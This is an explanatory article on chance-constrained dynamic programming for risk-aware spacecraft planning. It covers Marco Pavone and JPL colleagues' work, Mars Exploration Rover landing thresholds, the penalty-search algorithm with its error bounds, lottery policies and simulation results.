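# Marco Pavone's chance-constrained planning for space exploration with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

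## Mission risk as a probability, and the work with JPL

Chance-constrained dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost among those whose probability of failure does not exceed a limit set by the user, such as 1%. Marco Pavone, a roboticist at Stanford University, worked on it with Masahiro Ono, Yoshiaki Kuwata and J. (Bob) Balaram, current or former engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014), published in 2015, presents an algorithm for the problem and reports simulations of path planning, a Mars landing and a lunar landing.

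Suppose a Mars lander gets three chances to correct its course on the way down: during entry into the atmosphere, under rocket power after the parachute, and just above the ground, when its sensors can pick out individual rocks. Before each correction, the onboard computer estimates where the lander would touch down with no further steering. This estimated spot is the state. The correction shifts it to a new aim point, within the distance the fuel allows, and then winds or imperfect thrusters push the lander off that point by a random amount. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state at every stage, which here means the next aim point for any estimated touchdown spot before each of the three corrections. A policy therefore already covers the response to an unexpected gust, which would leave a single planned trajectory of little use.

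Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last stage, one stage at a time, which avoids enumerating every sequence of gusts and responses. For each possible state just before the final correction, it finds the aim point with the lowest expected cost, where the cost might be the distance a rover must then drive to reach the rocks that scientists want to study. It then uses those costs to choose the middle correction, and the costs of the middle correction to choose the one during entry.

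Ono and colleagues point out that this suits spacecraft, because engineers can do the heavy computing in advance and store the policy in a look-up table that even a slow flight computer can use. The lander has to act alone anyway. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the descent lasted 7 minutes.

A joint chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of any violation over the whole mission stay at or below a set limit, the risk bound Δ. For a mission with N stages it reads:

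Pr(safe at stage 1, and at stage 2, … and at stage N) ≥ 1 − Δ

The word "joint" matters because capping the risk of each step does very little to cap the risk of the whole mission. If a rover takes 50 steps over rough ground, with an independent 1% chance of hitting something at each step, its chance of hitting something along the way is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

### The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity

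Mission managers stated risk in this form well before the algorithm existed. The two Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004 after cruises with up to six planned course corrections each. To help decide whether to make a correction, controllers calculated the probability that the landing would be "in-spec", meaning within the limits of the landing system. If the probability was at least 91% for Spirit or 96% for Opportunity, this factor counted as "green" and gave no reason to fire the thrusters. A review meeting had approved these thresholds in March 2003. Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues describe the calculation in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis* and note that it was one of several factors in each decision.

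The calculation had two halves. Navigators simulated many descents with varied entry conditions, air densities and winds. The results gave an ellipse on the ground, a little over 70 km long and 8 to 10 km wide by the end, that held 99% of the expected landing points. Separately, engineers simulated touchdowns on each kind of terrain in the area. For Gusev crater, Spirit's site, they put the in-spec probability at 97.6% on cratered plains and 89.4% on rougher "etched" ground. They set it to zero in fresh craters and wherever the winds looked too strong. The overall figure is a weighted sum:

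P(in-spec) = Σ P(landing on terrain i) × P(in-spec landing on terrain i)

Before Spirit's last correction, this figure was between 38% and 47%, because the edge of a hazardous area ran very near the centre of the ellipse. It rose to 97% after the thrusters fired on 26 December 2003. Opportunity's figure rose from 0% to 99% with its manoeuvre of 16 January 2004. Until then, the spacecraft had been on course to enter the atmosphere more than 2 degrees too steeply, well beyond what its landing system could handle.

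Ono and colleagues describe these percentages as thresholds on the probability of a safe landing, but "in-spec" is stricter than "safe": the analysts scored every large fresh crater as unsurvivable while noting that a lander would survive in many of them. They also attached an uncertainty of about ±2% to the terrain figures. Still, the form of the rule is clear. People outside the calculation choose a number, and the plan has to meet it. Expressed as risk bounds, the thresholds were 9% for Spirit and 4% for Opportunity.

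### Why a penalty does not give a limit

Ordinary dynamic programming minimises only the expected cost, and the usual way to make it cautious is to add a large cost to every failure. In a short item on the JPL algorithm, NASA Tech Briefs (2013) objected that this penalty is arbitrary and that the approach "cannot explicitly bound the probability of mission failure".

Suppose a planner must choose between two landing sites. Site A has an expected drive of 600 m and a 2% risk of failure, while site B has an expected drive of 640 m and a 0.1% risk. If the penalty for failure is equivalent to 1,000 m of driving, site A scores 600 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 620 and site B scores 640 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 641. The planner picks A, which has the lower score, and accepts the 2% risk. If the penalty is 3,000 m, A scores 660 and B scores 643, so the planner picks B.

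The switch happens at a penalty of about 2,105 m, which depends entirely on these two sites. On other terrain, the same 3,000 m penalty might lead to a risk of 0.01%, or of 5%. An engineer told to keep the risk under 1% cannot work out the right penalty from that limit alone. She has to guess a penalty, solve the whole problem, check the resulting risk and guess again. The 2015 algorithm replaces this guessing with a systematic search.

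Ono and colleagues trace chance constraints back to a 1959 paper, and their use in dynamic programming to studies of water management in the 1970s. But established methods for constrained dynamic programming require the constraint, like the cost, to be a sum of contributions from the separate stages, and the probability of at least one failure is not such a sum. One of the reservoir studies limited the expected number of failures instead. The 2015 paper uses nearly the same quantity in place of the failure probability, which makes its plans somewhat more cautious than necessary.

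### The 2012 study of landing and driving

Pavone received his doctorate from MIT in 2010 and was a Research Technologist in JPL's Robotics Section before he joined Stanford. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's profile *Marco Pavone*, he worked at JPL on the end-to-end design of a Mars sample return mission and later continued to work with the laboratory as a Research Affiliate.

Engineers traditionally studied a rover's landing and drive separately and looked at the combination only late in development, a habit that sample return makes expensive. In 2011 Kuwata and Balaram presented JPL's *Combined EDL-Mobility Analysis Trade Study Tool (CEMAT)*, a tool for planning the two together by weighing where to put the landing ellipse against how far the rover could drive. EDL stands for entry, descent and landing, the phase from reaching a planet's atmosphere to touchdown. NASA's Mars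 Technology Program sponsored the tool so that designers could trade one part of a mission against another and over-design each part less.

The work continued with *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, which Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram wrote for the 2012 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. The paper used a rover concept for 2018 to study whether a mission should spend its limited money and mass on fuel to land closer to the target or on a rover that can get over larger rocks and around hazards. Two landing technologies were new at the time. Powered-descent guidance uses the lander's rockets to divert it towards a better spot on a stored map. Hazard detection and avoidance lets the lander make a last small sidestep around rocks too small to show up in images from orbit.

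They cut the mission into four decisions:

1. where the parachute descent should end and the rockets ignite, with winds then carrying the lander away from that point;
2. where to aim with powered-descent guidance;
3. where to aim with the final sidestep;
4. which route the rover should drive to its science targets.

Each of the two diverts has a maximum distance and an execution error. The mission fails if the lander comes down on a hazard or if no safe route leads from the landing spot to the targets. They left the risk of the rover breaking down during the drive for later work. The goal was the shortest expected drive with a failure probability under 1%.

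A fully probabilistic treatment needs a distribution for every error. Engineers could model the scatter at entry fairly well, but for the two new technologies they had only bounds on the size of the errors. Kuwata and colleagues therefore combined probabilistic and worst-case analysis. For every possible ignition point, they computed the drive that would follow if the later errors were as bad as their bounds allowed. The ignition points where this worst case is a failed mission form a failure set. The planner considers only ignition targets from which the chance of drifting into the failure set is below 1%. It then picks the target with the shortest worst-case drive, averaged over the ignition points outside the failure set. The overall failure probability stays under 1% as long as the error bounds are right, because no error within the bounds can end the mission from a point outside the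 failure set.

They did the calculations for a real Martian site, East Margaritifer, using a map 5 km on a side with 1 m cells. The rover had to visit 7 of 12 science targets. The entry scatter was a circle with a radius of 1,000 m. Powered-descent guidance could move the lander 300 m with an error of up to 100 m, and hazard avoidance could move it 2 m with an error of up to 1 m.

| Landing technology | Expected drive |
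|---|---|
| Neither | 10,443 m |
| Hazard avoidance only | 9,145 m |
| Both | 8,657 m |
| Powered-descent guidance only | no feasible landing site |

A two-metre sidestep thus saved about 1,300 m of driving, and the 300 m divert on top of it saved a further 488 m.

In the bottom row, the lander with more control surprisingly does worse than the lander with less, because of the 100 m error and how the model handles it. With neither technology, the lander comes down at random over a wide area, and a few scattered rocks are tolerable as long as the chance of hitting one stays under 1%. With powered-descent guidance, the worst-case rule applies, so a single rock within 100 m disqualifies an aim point, however unlikely the lander is to hit it. Each small rock therefore rules out a disc 200 m across. On ground with scattered rocks, this left so little usable area that no ignition target on the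 map met the 1% limit.

With hazard avoidance switched on, any combination of execution error and divert distance still allowed 100% success in this example. This is because the calculation runs backwards, handling the final sidestep first. A lander that can move 2 m can avoid a small rock, so the calculation removes small rocks from the map before it enlarges hazards to account for the 100 m error.

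Some of that infeasibility probably comes from the worst-case assumption rather than from powered-descent guidance. If the 100 m error had a probability distribution, a lone rock at the edge of the circle would add little risk. Ono and colleagues later adopted this descent model and its method for computing the drives, but replaced the worst-case bounds with random errors at every stage.

### Who devised the algorithm

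A second paper at the same 2012 conference, *Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming*, is by Ono, Kuwata and Balaram, without Pavone. Its abstract already describes the core of the 2015 algorithm: a reformulation of the joint chance constraint that dynamic programming can handle, a root-finding search, and proven bounds on the error of the result. It also reports tests on path planning and on a Mars landing with four million states per time step. NASA Tech Briefs credited Ono and Kuwata when it described the algorithm in July 2013 as a way to handle uncertainty over several stages within CEMAT.

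The 2015 abstract adds the lunar landing and numerical support for the claim that the method is only slightly over-cautious. The algorithm therefore can't be called Pavone's invention. His documented contributions are the 2012 landing and driving study, which supplied the descent model, and co-authorship of the 2015 paper, which doesn't specify what each author did.

By the time of that paper, the group had spread out, with Ono and Balaram at JPL, Pavone at Stanford, and Kuwata at the rocket company SpaceX. NASA funded the research, which took place at JPL under a contract with the agency. A grant from NASA's Space Technology Research Grants Program supported Pavone in part.

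### The Resilient Spacecraft Executive, and Pavone's later space work

Also in 2012, the Keck Institute for Space Studies held a workshop on resilient space systems. Ono and colleagues report that experts from NASA centres and universities concluded there that spacecraft able to weigh risks on board would significantly help missions such as a comet sample return or a Saturn probe. The participants proposed a software design for this, the Resilient Spacecraft Executive, with chance-constrained planning as a core component.

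*A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* describes a first version of the architecture, which McGhan, Murray and colleagues built partly with a Keck Institute grant. Their coauthors include Ono but not Pavone. Operators send goals and an acceptable level of risk instead of the traditional list of commands. A "deliberative" layer plans the route, a "habitual" layer carries it out with routines engineers have prepared in advance, and a "reflexive" layer consists of ordinary flight-control software.

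The route planner divides the permitted risk equally among the obstacles on its map and finds a path that keeps the risk from each obstacle within its share. The path ran close to the obstacles when the limit was 1 in 100 and kept a wider margin when it was 1 in a million. In simulated drives, the software went around an unexpected obstacle and replanned after a motor weakened. When the motor failed completely, the software stopped the rover and called for human help.

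The Executive adopted the idea of a chance constraint more than the algorithm. Its planner was a simplified form of p-Sulu, an MIT group's program that produces a sequence of actions rather than a policy for every state. McGhan and colleagues treated the planner as a placeholder and had not yet run the system on a physical robot.

Pavone's recent space research has other partners. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports a test on 13 February 2025 with Astrobee, a free-flying robot from NASA's Ames Research Center. A neural network proposed an initial trajectory, and a conventional optimiser adjusted it to meet the safety constraints. In manoeuvres with rotation, the optimiser needed 60% fewer iterations than when it started from a straight line.

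*PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, October 2026), which Pavone co-authored, presents a tool for designing spacecraft rendezvous from plain-language requests. An AI coding agent writes the constraints and a separate optimiser solves for the trajectory. Of the trajectories produced from 50 test requests, 94% met the intent of the request. Neither paper lists an author from JPL. Both use deterministic models of motion, so their limits are fixed distances and speeds rather than probabilities of failure. Pavone is now Professor of Aeronautics and Astronautics at Stanford, where he directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory. He is also NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research, according to the company's profile *Marco Pavone*.

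## How the algorithm keeps the failure probability under a bound

The 2015 algorithm applies to any system that moves through a fixed number of stages, N. At stage k the system is in a state x(k), the controller chooses an action u(k), and chance adds a disturbance w(k). Together they determine the next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

For the Mars lander, the next state is u(k) + w(k), the aim point plus the error. Ono and colleagues assume that the controller observes the state exactly at every stage and that engineers know the probability distribution of the disturbance. If either assumption is wrong, the bound on the failure probability may not hold.

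With a cost g for each stage and a final cost G, the task is to find the policy that does the following:

minimise E[ g(x(0), u(0)) + … + g(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + G(x(N)) ]

subject to Pr( x(k) is in the allowed region for every k from 1 to N ) ≥ 1 − Δ

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible disturbances.

The cost is a sum over stages, so the cost still to come depends only on where the system is now. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues write the constraint as a product. Each stage scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if not, and the scores are multiplied, so the result depends on the whole history. If two rovers stand on the same square at stage 10 but one hit a rock at stage 3, that rover has already failed and further collisions can't change its result, while the other can still finish safely. The best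 action may differ between them, but a policy based only on the current square has to give both the same one. Schmid and colleagues solve the problem exactly by adding a safe-or-failed flag to the state, whereas the 2015 paper changes the constraint.

### From a probability to a count

Let I(k) equal 1 if the state at stage k lies outside the allowed region, and 0 otherwise. Adding these up gives the number of violations in a run. Ono and colleagues replace the joint chance constraint with a limit on the expected number:

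E[ I(1) + I(2) + … + I(N) ] ≤ Δ

This is a sum over stages. The replacement is safe because of Boole's inequality, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The expected value of I(k) is the probability of a violation at stage k, so:

Pr(no violation) = 1 − Pr(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − E[ I(1) + … + I(N) ] ≥ 1 − Δ

Any policy that meets the new limit therefore meets the original one. The reverse does not hold, because a run with several violations counts once towards the failure probability but several times towards the expected number of violations. For example, a rover that stays in a forbidden area for three steps counts as one failure but adds three violations.

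If three stages have independent risks of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.2%, for example, the risks sum to 0.9%, while the true failure probability is 1 − 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.998, or about 0.897%. The two figures are close because double failures are very rare. For independent failures, Ono and colleagues put the overestimate on the order of Δ², so it shrinks quickly as the risk bound Δ gets tighter.

The limit applies only to the total risk, so the stages need not have equal shares. NASA Tech Briefs calls this "risk allocation". A policy can take most of its risk at the stage where that improves the objective most, and very little elsewhere.

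### A price for each violation

The next step moves the limit into the cost. The algorithm charges a price λ, the dual variable, for each violation. The price has the same unit as the cost, which for the lander is metres of driving. For a given λ, the lowest achievable total is:

q(λ) = min over all policies of { E[cost] + λ × E[number of violations] } − λΔ

The last term subtracts an allowance for the violations that the limit permits. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy minimizes the objective.

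With λ fixed, this is an ordinary dynamic programming problem with one extra charge. Write I(x) for the violation score of state x, and J(k, x) for the lowest expected charge from stage k onwards. The backward recursion is:

J(N, x) = G(x) + λI(x)

J(k, x) = min over u of { g(x, u) + λI(x) + E[ J(k+1, f(x, u, w)) ] }

The starting state carries no violation charge, since no action can change it. The minimising actions make up the policy.

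This gives the cheapest policy at that price, but not how risky it is. A second backward pass works out the risk-to-go, which is the expected number of violations under the policy:

r(N, x) = I(x)

r(k, x) = I(x) + E[ r(k+1, f(x, u, w)) ]

This pass does not minimise anything, because u is the action the policy already prescribes. The value at the starting state, r(λ), is an upper bound on the mission's failure probability. The policy's expected cost is h(λ) = q(λ) − λ(r(λ) − Δ), so computing it does not require a third pass.

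Up to this point, λ is no different from the penalty that engineers would otherwise have to guess.

### Searching for the price

What makes a systematic search possible is that raising the price never raises the risk-to-go. Suppose policy A is the cheapest at price λ and policy B is the cheapest at a higher price λ′. Then:

cost(A) + λr(A) ≤ cost(B) + λr(B)

cost(B) + λ′r(B) ≤ cost(A) + λ′r(A)

Adding these and cancelling the costs leaves (λ′ − λ)(r(B) − r(A)) ≤ 0, so B can't be riskier than A. The algorithm therefore only has to find the value of λ at which the risk-to-go crosses Δ.

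The algorithm begins with two checks. First, it sets λ to zero and finds the lowest-cost policy, ignoring risk. If that policy's risk-to-go is within Δ, the constraint is inactive and the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm ignores cost and finds the smallest expected number of violations that any policy can achieve. If even this exceeds Δ, it reports that the problem is infeasible. Because this second check uses the expected number of violations, it can reject a mission that the original probability constraint would allow. Schmid and colleagues found such a case in a fishery model.

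If the problem passes both checks, the search starts from an interval. The lower end, λL, is zero, where the policy is too risky. The upper end, λU, is a price high enough to bring the risk-to-go within Δ. Each iteration tries a price inside the interval and runs both backward passes. If the risk-to-go is above Δ, the price becomes the new λL, and if it is below, the new λU. Bisection always tries the midpoint. Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, which also uses earlier results to predict where the crossing lies and is at least as fast. The search stops when

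(λU − λL) × (Δ − r(λU)) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance set by the user. The algorithm returns the policy for λU, which always meets the limit.

Each iteration solves the whole planning problem again, with four million states per stage in the Mars case, so the number of iterations matters. To reach an error of ε, bisection needs on the order of log(1/ε) iterations. Subgradient methods, which are generally used for problems like this, move λ up or down in steps that depend on how far the risk is from the limit, and they need on the order of 1/ε² iterations. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, bisection needs about 10 iterations and subgradient methods need about a million. Bisection works here because there is only one constraint, and so only one multiplier, λ. A mission with separate limits on crashing and running out of fuel, for example, would need two multipliers, and searching a single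 interval would no longer be enough.

### Two landing sites

Suppose a planner must choose between site D, with an expected drive of 600 m and a 2% risk, and site E, with 650 m and 0.05%. The risk bound is 1%. With a penalty of λ on risk, D's total is 600 + 0.02λ and E's is 650 + 0.0005λ, so the planner switches from D to E when λ rises above about 2,564.

Suppose the search for the penalty begins with the interval from 0 to 10,000. At a penalty of 5,000, D's total is 700 and E's is 652.5. E has the lower total and is within the bound, so the upper end drops to 5,000. At 2,500, D's total is 650 and E's is 651.25. D now has the lower total but is too risky, so the lower end rises to 2,500. After 17 halvings the interval is narrow enough for a tolerance of 0.001 m, and the algorithm returns E.

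E has a risk-to-go of only 0.05%, against the permitted 1%. No value of the failure penalty gives a risk-to-go of exactly 1%, because the risk jumps from 2% to 0.05% when the choice changes. The same thing happened in the Mars simulation, where Ono and colleagues set a risk bound of 0.1% and obtained a policy with a risk-to-go of only 0.016%. At a penalty of about 800, the best aim point had jumped from near one science target, labelled D on their map, to near another, labelled E, with fewer obstacles around it.

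### What the error bounds guarantee

Ono and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the result can be from the best possible one. The stopping rule enforces a bound on the dual value, which is that q(λU) is within ε of q*, the maximum of q. This holds because each policy defines a straight line with slope r − Δ, and q is equal to the lowest line at each λ. So q is never above the line for the policy at λU, and between λL and λU that line is at most ε above q(λU).

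The other bound is the one a mission planner would care about. It compares the cost of the returned policy with h*, the lowest cost of any policy that meets the limit on expected violations. A policy that meets the limit pays for at most Δ violations and gets credit for exactly Δ, so q can never exceed h*. It follows that the returned policy costs at most this much more than the best one:

h(λU) − q(λU) = λU × (Δ − r(λU))

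This is the risk penalty multiplied by the unused part of the risk bound. (The paper also computes a similar figure from λL and takes the smaller of the two.) It is 2,564 × 0.0095, or 24.4 m, for the two sites and 0.67 m for the Mars case with the jump.

The user can't choose this second figure in advance, and when the risk jumps as it does here, more iterations won't bring it down to zero. The algorithm can also miss a better plan. Suppose the illustration includes a site F, with an expected drive of 640 m and a 0.9% risk. F meets the bound and beats E by 10 m. But with a risk penalty of 2,564, F's total is about 663, while D and E each total about 651. No other penalty gives F the lowest total either, so the algorithm will never return it. The guarantee is still correct, since 10 m is less than 24.4 m, but it is fairly loose. It also leaves out any increase in the objective due to Boole's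 inequality, because h* is the optimal value under the constraint on the expected number of violations rather than the original probability constraint.

Finding F directly is hard in general. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy, meaning one with no random draws, is NP-hard under a limit on an expected total, so no known method is fast on every such problem. McMahan's algorithm gets close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time by adding to the state a target for how much value the policy must still deliver. This guarantee limits how fast the computing time grows with the size of the problem, but it doesn't establish whether the method would be practical with four million states per stage.

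### Closing the gap with a lottery

The difference between h* and q* is the duality gap. With only sites D and E to choose from, h* is 650 m and q* is about 625.6 m. A planner can achieve an expected drive of q* by choosing the target at random, with a 48.7% chance of D and a 51.3% chance of E, which makes the overall risk exactly 1%.

Ono, El Chamie, Pavone and a fourth author treat the general case in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016). Their controller picks a policy at random before the start and follows it to the end. They prove that a problem with K constraints needs a mixture of at most K + 1 policies, so two are enough for a single risk bound. They also prove that the improvement over the best single policy equals the duality gap.

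Each policy is a point on a graph with risk on one axis and cost on the other. A lottery between two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them. The line from E to D passes through 628 m at a risk of 0.9%, so a lottery with the same risk as site F has a cost 12 m lower than F's. If no such line passes below the points for single policies, the gap is zero and a lottery doesn't lower the cost.

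Finding the mixture takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already found both policies, one at each end of the interval. In a path-planning test, solving for the mixture took 20.52 seconds, compared with 20.38 seconds for a single policy.

| Case | Risk bound | Cautious policy | Riskier policy | Chance of drawing the riskier policy | Expected cost of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
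| Sites D and E (illustration) | 1% | 650 m, 0.05% risk | 600 m, 2% risk | 48.7% | 625.6 m |
| Path planning | 2% | 130.8 units, 0.64% risk | 98.7 units, 2.28% risk | 83.0% | 104.2 units |
| Mars landing | 0.1% | 645.49 m, 0.016% risk | 641.02 m, 0.574% risk | 15.1% | 644.82 m |

The lottery shortens the expected path by 20% in the path-planning test and by only 0.67 m in the Mars landing. (The 2015 paper gives 644.82 m as the expected cost of a single policy in what looks like the same Mars case. That figure is probably the dual value, and the policy's actual expected cost is 645.49 m.) The 2016 team also tested a planner that fixes its actions in advance, using 200 maps with randomly placed obstacles. The lottery lowered the cost on 37 of them, often only marginally.

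*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) studies constrained Markov decision processes, the general class to which the 2015 reformulation belongs. It proves that deterministic policies also have no gap if the problem is "non-atomic", which roughly means that no single state has a positive probability. Small random differences in the state can then replace the random choice between policies. This probably wouldn't help the Mars lander, because its first aim point, the one that jumps from D to E, is chosen from a single known starting state.

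### Whether a mission could accept a lottery

In 2016 Ono and colleagues acknowledged that choosing a landing site at random "may sound unrealistic", but defended the idea with the example of a fleet. If 1,000 vehicles have to land and 999 must succeed, the optimal plan sends 849 to the safer site and 151 to the riskier one. This requires no random choice, and the expected loss is about one vehicle. But each of those 151 landers faces a risk of 0.574%, nearly six times the overall limit.

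For a single vehicle, they write, the failure probability depends on whether the observer knows the result of the draw. Once the result is known, what remains is an ordinary plan, which may exceed the limit. For an observer who doesn't know the result, the overall probability still applies, and it stays within the limit.

This second defence is hard to apply to a real mission, because the people responsible for the risk would know the target. The controllers of Spirit and Opportunity compared their thresholds with the probability for the spacecraft's actual trajectory. If they had drawn the riskier Mars policy, the same kind of check would have shown a 0.574% risk against a limit of 0.1%. Explaining that the draw could have selected the other policy would hardly have helped.

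People in other fields have similar reservations about random policies. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) gives medical decision-making as an area where people prefer a deterministic policy even when a random one performs better. McMahan argues that automated systems should be predictable and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. That objection is weaker against the 2016 scheme, which makes one random draw at the start and is then as predictable as any other policy.

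A more basic problem is that failed runs with low costs can make the average over many runs look good. Schmid and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the standard problem, which combines an expected cost with an overall probability, suits tasks that start afresh and repeat endlessly, with nothing further at stake after a violation. A flagship Mars landing, by contrast, happens only once. In a follow-up, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), Schmid, Miller and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target with a probability of 60%. On the simplest map, successful runs under the standard policy cost 16.38 on average and failed runs only 0.96. The robot was allowed to fail in 40% of runs, and in most of the failed runs it stayed near the start and saved its energy. Schmid, Miller and colleagues instead minimised the cost of the safe runs alone, which cut the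 average cost of a successful run from 9.21 to 7.04 on a map with scattered round obstacles.

The Mars example may have a mild form of the same problem. The 2015 paper's map of final-stage costs shows hazards as flat areas with a value of λ, which suggests that a crashed lander is assigned the violation penalty but no driving distance. If so, each crash lowers the average driving distance. Among successful landings, the riskier policy would then shorten the average drive by less than 1 m compared with the cautious one, instead of the 4.5 m in the table. For a single lander, that is a very small gain for 36 times the risk, so leaving part of the risk bound unused, as the 2015 algorithm does, looks like the better choice.

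## Simulation results and how cautious the bound is

Jumps in the risk as the penalty λ changes can make the 2015 algorithm more cautious than the user asked for, and so can Boole's inequality. Ono and colleagues examined both effects in MATLAB simulations on a computer with a 2.93 GHz Intel Core 2 processor and 2 GB of memory.

### Path planning

In the path-planning test, a vehicle has 50 steps to cross a grid of 100 by 100 cells from a random start to a random goal. At each step it can move up to 5 cells, and then a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1.67 cells in each direction pushes it off course. The penalty is 1 for missing the goal cell at the last step and 0.00001 for each cell of path length. The expected total penalty is therefore almost entirely the probability of missing the goal, which is high because the last disturbance usually knocks the vehicle off the goal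 cell.

On 100 maps with five random obstacles each, the average cost was about 0.8855 at every risk bound, but tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average undisturbed path by 5.6%, from 82.6 to 87.2 cells. Average computing times were between 12 and 17 seconds.

To measure the caution directly, Ono and colleagues used one of these maps to compute a policy for each of three risk bounds, then simulated each policy 10,000 times.

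| Risk bound | Risk-to-go | Simulated failure rate | Failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% | 805 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 6 |

The gap between the risk bound and the risk-to-go comes from jumps in the risk and from the tolerance of the search. The gap between the risk-to-go and the failure rate comes from Boole's inequality, and its size has a simple meaning:

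expected violations = Pr(failure) × average number of violations in a failed run

A failed run contained 1.08 violations on average in the 10% case (8.70 / 8.05) and 1.17 in the 1% case. Both averages are close to 1, probably because the policy is penalized for every step inside an obstacle and the vehicle can usually get out in one move.

The argument that the overestimate shrinks with the square of the risk bound applies only to independent failures, for which a risk-to-go of 0.95% would overstate the failure probability by less than 0.005 percentage points. The overestimate in the simulation was 0.14 points, although sampling error is about 0.09 points. A vehicle inside an obstacle may well still be there one step later, so its failures aren't independent.

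Six failures are too few to confirm the 0.1% bound by sampling. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would produce six or fewer failures in about 13% of such tests, and one with a slightly higher rate could too. The assurance that the policy meets the bound comes from the proof, which holds if the model is right.

The model also checks the vehicle's position only at the end of each step, so a vehicle that moves 5 cells at a time could cross the corner of an obstacle without this being counted as a violation. In their 2026 simulations, Schmid and colleagues avoided this by checking the straight line between consecutive positions.

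### Landing on Mars and the Moon

The Mars test used a 2 km square of East Margaritifer, divided into 1 m cells, which gave four million states per stage. Images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter showed where slopes or rocks ruled out a landing. The objective function was the length of the shortest drive from the landing spot to a set number of the nine possible science targets.

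The three corrections could move the aim point by up to 3,000 m, 20 m and 6 m, with three-standard-deviation errors of 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively. Since the first correction could reach any cell on the map, the main decision was where to aim at the start.

| Risk bound | Risk-to-go | Expected drive | First aim point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | near target D |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | near target E |
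| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | near target E |

Making the bound a hundred times tighter adds less than 8 m to the drive, or 1.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the jump from D to E, which also left most of the permitted 0.1% unused. A user who asked for 0.1% got almost the same plan as one who asked for 0.01%. If the policy's true drive length at the 0.1% bound is 645.49 m, as the 2016 paper on lotteries indicates, tightening the bound to 0.01% adds only about 5 cm.

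Boole's inequality probably plays no part in this unused risk. During the descent, a predicted landing spot on top of a rock is harmless if a later correction moves it. If failure can occur only at touchdown, the violation scores I(1) and I(2) are always zero, and:

E[ I(1) + I(2) + I(3) ] = E[ I(3) ] = Pr(landing on a hazard) = Pr(failure)

The expected number of violations then equals the failure probability. Ono and colleagues don't say whether they applied the hazard map to the earlier stages, but they call the risk-to-go in this test the "probability of failure", which fits this reading.

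With science targets in random places and a 0.1% bound, 40 runs took an average of 188 seconds each, with a standard deviation of 76 seconds. Each run needed about 16 iterations, at roughly 12 seconds per iteration. That is fast enough for engineers to compare many mission designs, and easily fast enough to compute a policy before landing.

Ono and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a brute-force search. They reduced the landing to its first correction, so that a computer could try all four million aim points, and ran 100 cases with random science targets. The algorithm found the exact optimum in 24 cases. In the other 76 it missed a better aim point, but its gap from the optimum always stayed within the proven bound. This comparison checks the search for the risk penalty, but it can't test the caution that Boole's inequality adds, because a single stage has only one possible violation.

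The lunar test added a choice of route from Earth. Low-energy transfers use the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun to save propellant, but they are slow. NASA's two GRAIL spacecraft took 112 and 113 days to reach the Moon. Some of these routes also let a lander arrive at a steeper angle, which shortens the ellipse where it may land. On flat ground, the ellipse's length is proportional to 1/sin(arrival angle).

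With at most 10 days for the transfer, the best available angle was 40° and the expected drive to two targets was 676.5 m. With up to 100 days, the angle rose to 73°, which makes the ellipse about a third shorter, and the expected drive fell to 648.5 m. The example shows that the algorithm can choose a trajectory as well as an aim point. It is weak evidence about real lunar missions, because it used the same Martian terrain and a loose risk bound of 10%.

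### An exact method with one extra bit

The results for the three path-planning policies are the 2015 paper's only direct measurement of the caution due to Boole's inequality. They show how far the algorithm overstates the risk, but not how much an exact policy would improve the objective.

An exact solution by dynamic programming was known to exist by 2022. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, obtained one by adding an extra variable to the state. That variable was itself a function, which made the problem much harder to compute. In 2023 Schmid and colleagues showed that their safe-or-failed flag, a single bit, is enough. The bit b starts at 1 if the initial state is safe, and then follows the rule:

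b(k+1) = b(k) if x(k+1) is safe, and 0 otherwise

Once b is 0 it stays 0, so its expected value at the end is exactly the probability that the whole path was safe. The planner receives a reward of λ if b is still 1 at the end. A search over λ then works much as it does in the 2015 algorithm.

The extra bit doubles the number of states but adds little computation. After a failure there is no reward left to protect, so the best action is the one that minimizes the original objective, however large that reward was. The computer can therefore work out those actions once and repeat the calculation only for states in which the path is still safe. Schmid and colleagues found their method slightly faster than the 2015 one.

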